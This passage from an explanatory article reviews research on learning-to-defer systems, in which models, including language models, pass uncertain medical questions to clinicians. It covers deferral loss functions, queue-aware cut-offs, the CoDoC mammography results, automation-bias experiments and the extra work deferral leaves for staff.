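where m is 1 if the person got that question right and 0 if not. When the person was wrong, this is the ordinary loss for training a classifier. When the person was right, the model can also lower its loss by giving "defer" a higher probability.

Let c be the person's chance of being right. At the minimum of this loss, the output for each answer is its true probability divided by 1 + c, and the output for "defer" is c/(1 + c). Suppose three answers have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If c is 0.7, the outputs are 0.35, 0.18 and 0.06, with 0.41 for "defer", so the system defers. If c is 0.5, they are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.07, with 0.33 for "defer", so it answers.

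A simpler method is to train a second model to predict whether the person will be right, then defer to the person whenever its confidence is higher than the first model's. Mozannar and Sontag compared this method with their own on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They simulated the person by drawing answers from the labels that fifty crowdworkers had given each image. The simulated person alone was right 95.2% of the time. Combined accuracy was 95.1% with the simpler method and 96.3% with theirs.

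These results also imply that people found the deferred images harder. With the joint method, the model answered 52% of the images and was right on 99.2% of those, so the simulated person must have been right on about 93% of the rest, compared with 95% of all images. Deferral can still help, as long as the model would have done even worse on those images.

A system that combines a model and a person can also be less fair than either one alone. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on offensive tweets, the model's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 3 points for the simulated person and 45 points for a system that combined the two by comparing their confidences.

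The model's uncertainty is still useful when the person's accuracy is known. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added uncertainty estimates to learning to defer. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs, their system reached the same F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) while deferring 36% of patients instead of 69%.

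### Applying it to language models

The joint method requires retraining the model, which a hospital usually can't do with a commercial language model. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) considers learning to defer impractical for large reasoning models that people use over the internet. It suggests instead choosing people to suit the model, by testing them only on the kind of question the model tends to get wrong. But the paper's own system assumes the person is always right, so its accuracy doesn't show what a real expert would add. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) suggests sending a language model's uncertain questions to more specialised models. This would avoid the need for a person, but it would still require knowing which model is better at which questions.

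In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a different limit, experts' time. In their simulation, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answers MedMCQA exam questions, and deferred questions join a queue. The simulation penalizes each wrong answer, each review and each round a question waits. The best rule still defers a question when the model's accuracy at that level of confidence is below a cut-off, but the cut-off falls as the queue grows.

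Suppose the penalty is 100 for an error, 5 for a review and 1 per round for each waiting question. The expert has a 50% chance of finishing a question in any round, and no more questions are coming. Adding a question to an empty queue then adds an expected waiting penalty of 1, while adding it to a queue of nine adds 19. The cut-off for deferral therefore falls from 0.94 to 0.76. A question that the model has an 85% chance of getting right would go to the expert if the queue were empty, but not if it already held nine questions.

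Their system needs no separate calibration set, because it learns how accurate the model is from the experts' reviews. But it learns only from questions it has deferred. If it treated a confidence level as safe too early, it would stop deferring those questions and get no reviews to correct the mistake. It therefore assumes that accuracy is low at every confidence level until enough reviews show otherwise. When the experts could not finish one question before the next arrived, the system had to take the queue into account to keep costs low.

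Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, so their rule would also send the rare conditions in the earlier example to a clinician who does worse than the model. Assigning experts a fixed error rate for each kind of question may not be enough either, because people's accuracy changes over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point to fatigue and cognitive biases in fields such as radiology and propose a rule that uses each expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. These changes in accuracy may matter more than usual for deferral, because a clinician who receives only the hardest questions could tire sooner.

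### Medical images and past readings

The best-known medical system of this kind, CoDoC, leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built it for image classifiers, not language models (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022). CoDoC learns from past cases that include the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates whether the model or the clinicians are more likely to be right, and it defers to the clinicians where they do better. The same approach would work with any language model that gives a usable confidence score.

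The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had cancer. Two readers normally examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Method | Cancers found | False alarms among women without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 67.6% | 3.9% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 6.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 4.9% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 3.1% |

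The last row has about a fifth fewer false alarms than two readers, although the paper's summary gives the reduction as 25%. The summary also reports a 66% reduction in clinicians' workload. The readers and the model together did better than either alone, which is the aim of deferral.

The results for tuberculosis were less consistent. The researchers combined clinicians with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays, and CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of them. For the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model and its clinicians have different weaknesses, or that the confidence score will reveal them.

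The researchers in this study used readers' previously recorded opinions to calculate what would have happened if images had been deferred. No clinician actually received a deferred image, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The method assumes that radiologists would read an image the same way when a machine has deferred it to them.

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* used past readings in the same way, for chest X-rays of patients with possible acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The model alone was 84.7% accurate and physicians alone were 80.8% accurate. When the model went first and deferred to physicians if uncertain, accuracy was 86.9%. If the model decided 79% of the cases, the maximum share possible, physicians must have been about 10 points more accurate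 than the model on the rest, even though they were less accurate overall.

In that study, the party that was weaker overall did better on the deferred cases, which is the reverse of the invented example with rare conditions. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver disease, found that radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early fibrosis.

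### What people do when they know the model deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether people behave differently when they know about the model. They asked 198 people online to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An image classifier had deferred all 80 photographs, which the researchers chose so that the classifier's answer was right for exactly half. Each participant saw some photographs with each of four messages.

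| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information about the model | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's answer | about 56% |
| The model deferred, and its answer | about 59% |

(The last two figures are calculated from the published averages.)

People did better when they were told that the model had deferred, perhaps because they expected a hard image and concentrated more. Showing them the model's answer did harm. Accuracy fell by 8.7 points when the answer was wrong and rose by only 5.1 points when it was right. This is anchoring, where people's judgement shifts towards a suggestion, and it was stronger when they were unsure.

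Given these two effects, showing people the model's answer would help on average if more than about 63% of the deferred answers were right. On the exam questions that Bentegeac and colleagues analysed, 66% of GPT-4o's answers below the cut-off were right, compared with 59% of Llama 3.1-70B's. If the effects were the same in medicine, which nobody has established, clinicians would do slightly better if they saw GPT-4o's answers and slightly worse if they saw Llama's.

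People also had trouble with the same images as the model. When they couldn't see its answer, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had misclassified, where they did no better than guessing. The model was right on 57.7% of the full set of deferred images. With that mix, the participants would have been right on about 60%, so deferring would have gained only two points. The people who originally labelled the dataset were right on about 96% of all its images. They were different people, but their average would have been a very poor guide to how well people do on the deferred images.

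*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with 259 clinicians. They treated hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them. The AI, which was not a language model, scored each of the three conditions separately. Each clinician treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to use a version that withheld some scores and displayed "the model defers to you".

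The results cover only the decisions for which the second version withheld the score.

| Condition | Accuracy | Unneeded treatment given | Needed treatment missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI score shown, usually wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral prevented the unneeded treatments that wrong scores had encouraged, but clinicians missed needed treatments more often than they had without the AI. They may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although every clinician in that group had to confirm that it wasn't one. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, though the researchers didn't test whether that difference was significant.

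The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may account for part of the difference from the first row. The comparison between the other two rows is more reliable because it was randomised. It suggests that withholding the scores greatly reduced unneeded treatment and made no difference to missed treatment. The accuracy of 55% doesn't quite match the error rates. If 41% of the cases that didn't need treatment were treated and 42% of those that did were not, accuracy should be between 58% and 59%. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each measure, which probably explains the mismatch. But the loss of accuracy compared with no AI may be smaller than it looks, and it wasn't statistically significant.

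The test also favored deferral, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They withheld every wrong score, and only 11% of the withheld scores were right. A real uncertainty score would leave some confident errors on the screen, and the second row shows how much harm those errors can do.

Deferral helped in the Serengeti study but at best made no difference in the hospital study. One difference is that people made a single decision about each photograph, while the clinicians could see the AI's scores for some conditions and not for others. If a language model answers part of a question and defers the rest, the situation may be closer to the hospital study.

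### When a language model defers

The closest study of deferral by a language model is Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 2 to judge whether reports of spinal scans described a narrowing at a given point in the spine. The confidence score came from a probe of the model's activations. For deferred cases, the person also received guidance consisting of the best reason for the diagnosis, the best reason against it, a conclusion and a probability.

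Twenty researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spinal specialists, judged the 30 most uncertain cases out of 540. They first answered each case alone, and if their answer differed from the model's, they saw the guidance and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate with the guidance, and on average they then did better than the model alone. They also responded differently to right and wrong advice, which suggests that they weren't simply deferring to the model.

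Asking people to commit to an answer first may have limited anchoring. But the study had no group that was told only that the model disagreed, so some of the improvement could have come from people taking a second look. People also got no guidance when they made the same mistake as the model, so the design did nothing to correct those errors. And because the participants weren't the clinicians who would do this work, the study doesn't show whether the system would beat ordinary practice.

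Two other studies tested assistance, where a clinician sees the AI's output on every case. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the AI and 65% without it. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, experts who had help from a version of Llama 3.1 70B were not substantially more accurate in diagnosing 200 cases, but they became better at recognising and explaining uncertainty.

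In the second study, the expert was wrong in 10 of 158 cases (6%) when the expert and the model agreed, and in 28 of 42 (67%) when they disagreed. Disagreement could therefore show which cases need another person, even where the model's answer is no better than the expert's.

No trial appears to have given clinicians the questions a language model deferred and then compared the combined accuracy with that of the clinicians alone and the model alone. Research on uncertainty scores rarely involves users. Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, analysed 40 methods of measuring language models' uncertainty and argued that the metrics researchers optimise don't necessarily reflect how useful a score is to the people who rely on it.

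### Workload, delay and the answers nobody checks

The share of questions deferred understates the work left for people, because hard questions take longer. Bondi and colleagues estimate that deferring 1% of the photographs would cut reviewing time from 302 hours a month to 3. But they calculated the 302 hours at ten seconds per image, and they also say an easy image takes about one second. At those speeds, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours, and the hardest 1% of images would take roughly 8% of that time. In a hospital, a system that deferred 20% of questions could easily leave staff with half their previous work.

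*Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* (Zhang and Fu, 2026) is a commentary on Quicker, a system that uses language models to draft clinical guideline recommendations in 20 to 40 minutes, work that commonly takes months. Zhang and Fu warn that if the system deferred too readily, it could withhold well-supported recommendations, delay care and lose the time it was meant to save. They want developers to count valid recommendations withheld as well as weak ones issued. They also want deferral to depend on the model's confidence in its own work and not on the strength of the medical evidence, since a model can summarise weak evidence correctly. They didn't test any of these proposals.

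Deferral may also lead staff to stop checking the answers that the system didn't flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 176 errors, suppose that staff who check everything catch half of the errors, which leaves 88. The hospital then defers the 300 medium- and low-confidence questions, whose answers include 120 errors, and staff stop checking the other 700 answers, which contain 56. Deferral leaves fewer errors than checking everything only if staff catch at least 89 of the 120, or about 74%, compared with the 50% they caught before, even though the deferred questions are harder.

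It is unclear how much people's checking changes in practice. Jabbour and colleagues couldn't measure it, because their deferring system never displayed a wrong score. Zhang and Fu recommend that people check a sample of the work at the steps where the system is known to be weakest, such as extracting numbers from studies, where Quicker's precision was about 72%. Unlike deferral by uncertainty, such checks could catch errors that the model makes with confidence.

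### Asking for a missing fact

Some deferred questions lack a fact that an expert wouldn't have either. Kompa and colleagues note that when a model is uncertain, somebody can seek human expertise or collect more data. In the AbstentionBench example of the dog whose weight is missing, a vet who receives only the owner's message can't give a dose either. The system should ask the owner, which is quicker and takes no expert time. In the MedAbstain test, annotators thought that an expert would decline most questions with a missing fact, so a clinician who couldn't reach the patient would have declined most of them too.

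A person may do better than the model because they have access to more facts. In the melanoma example, the doctor can run more tests, and Mozannar and Sontag allow for an expert who has information the model doesn't have. Tests with exam questions leave out this advantage, because the person and the model read the same text. These tests could therefore underestimate what a clinician with the patient in the room would add.

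Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) object in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that learning to defer makes either the person or the model decide, so the person can only give an answer. They propose learning to ask, in which the system requests input from an expert and passes it to a second model trained to use it. A nurse could then supply an examination finding without having to make the diagnosis. For a language model, the uncertainty score would have to show not only whether an answer is likely to be wrong, but also whether a fact or an expert's judgement is missing. Scores such as semantic entropy don't distinguish a missing fact from a missing judgement.
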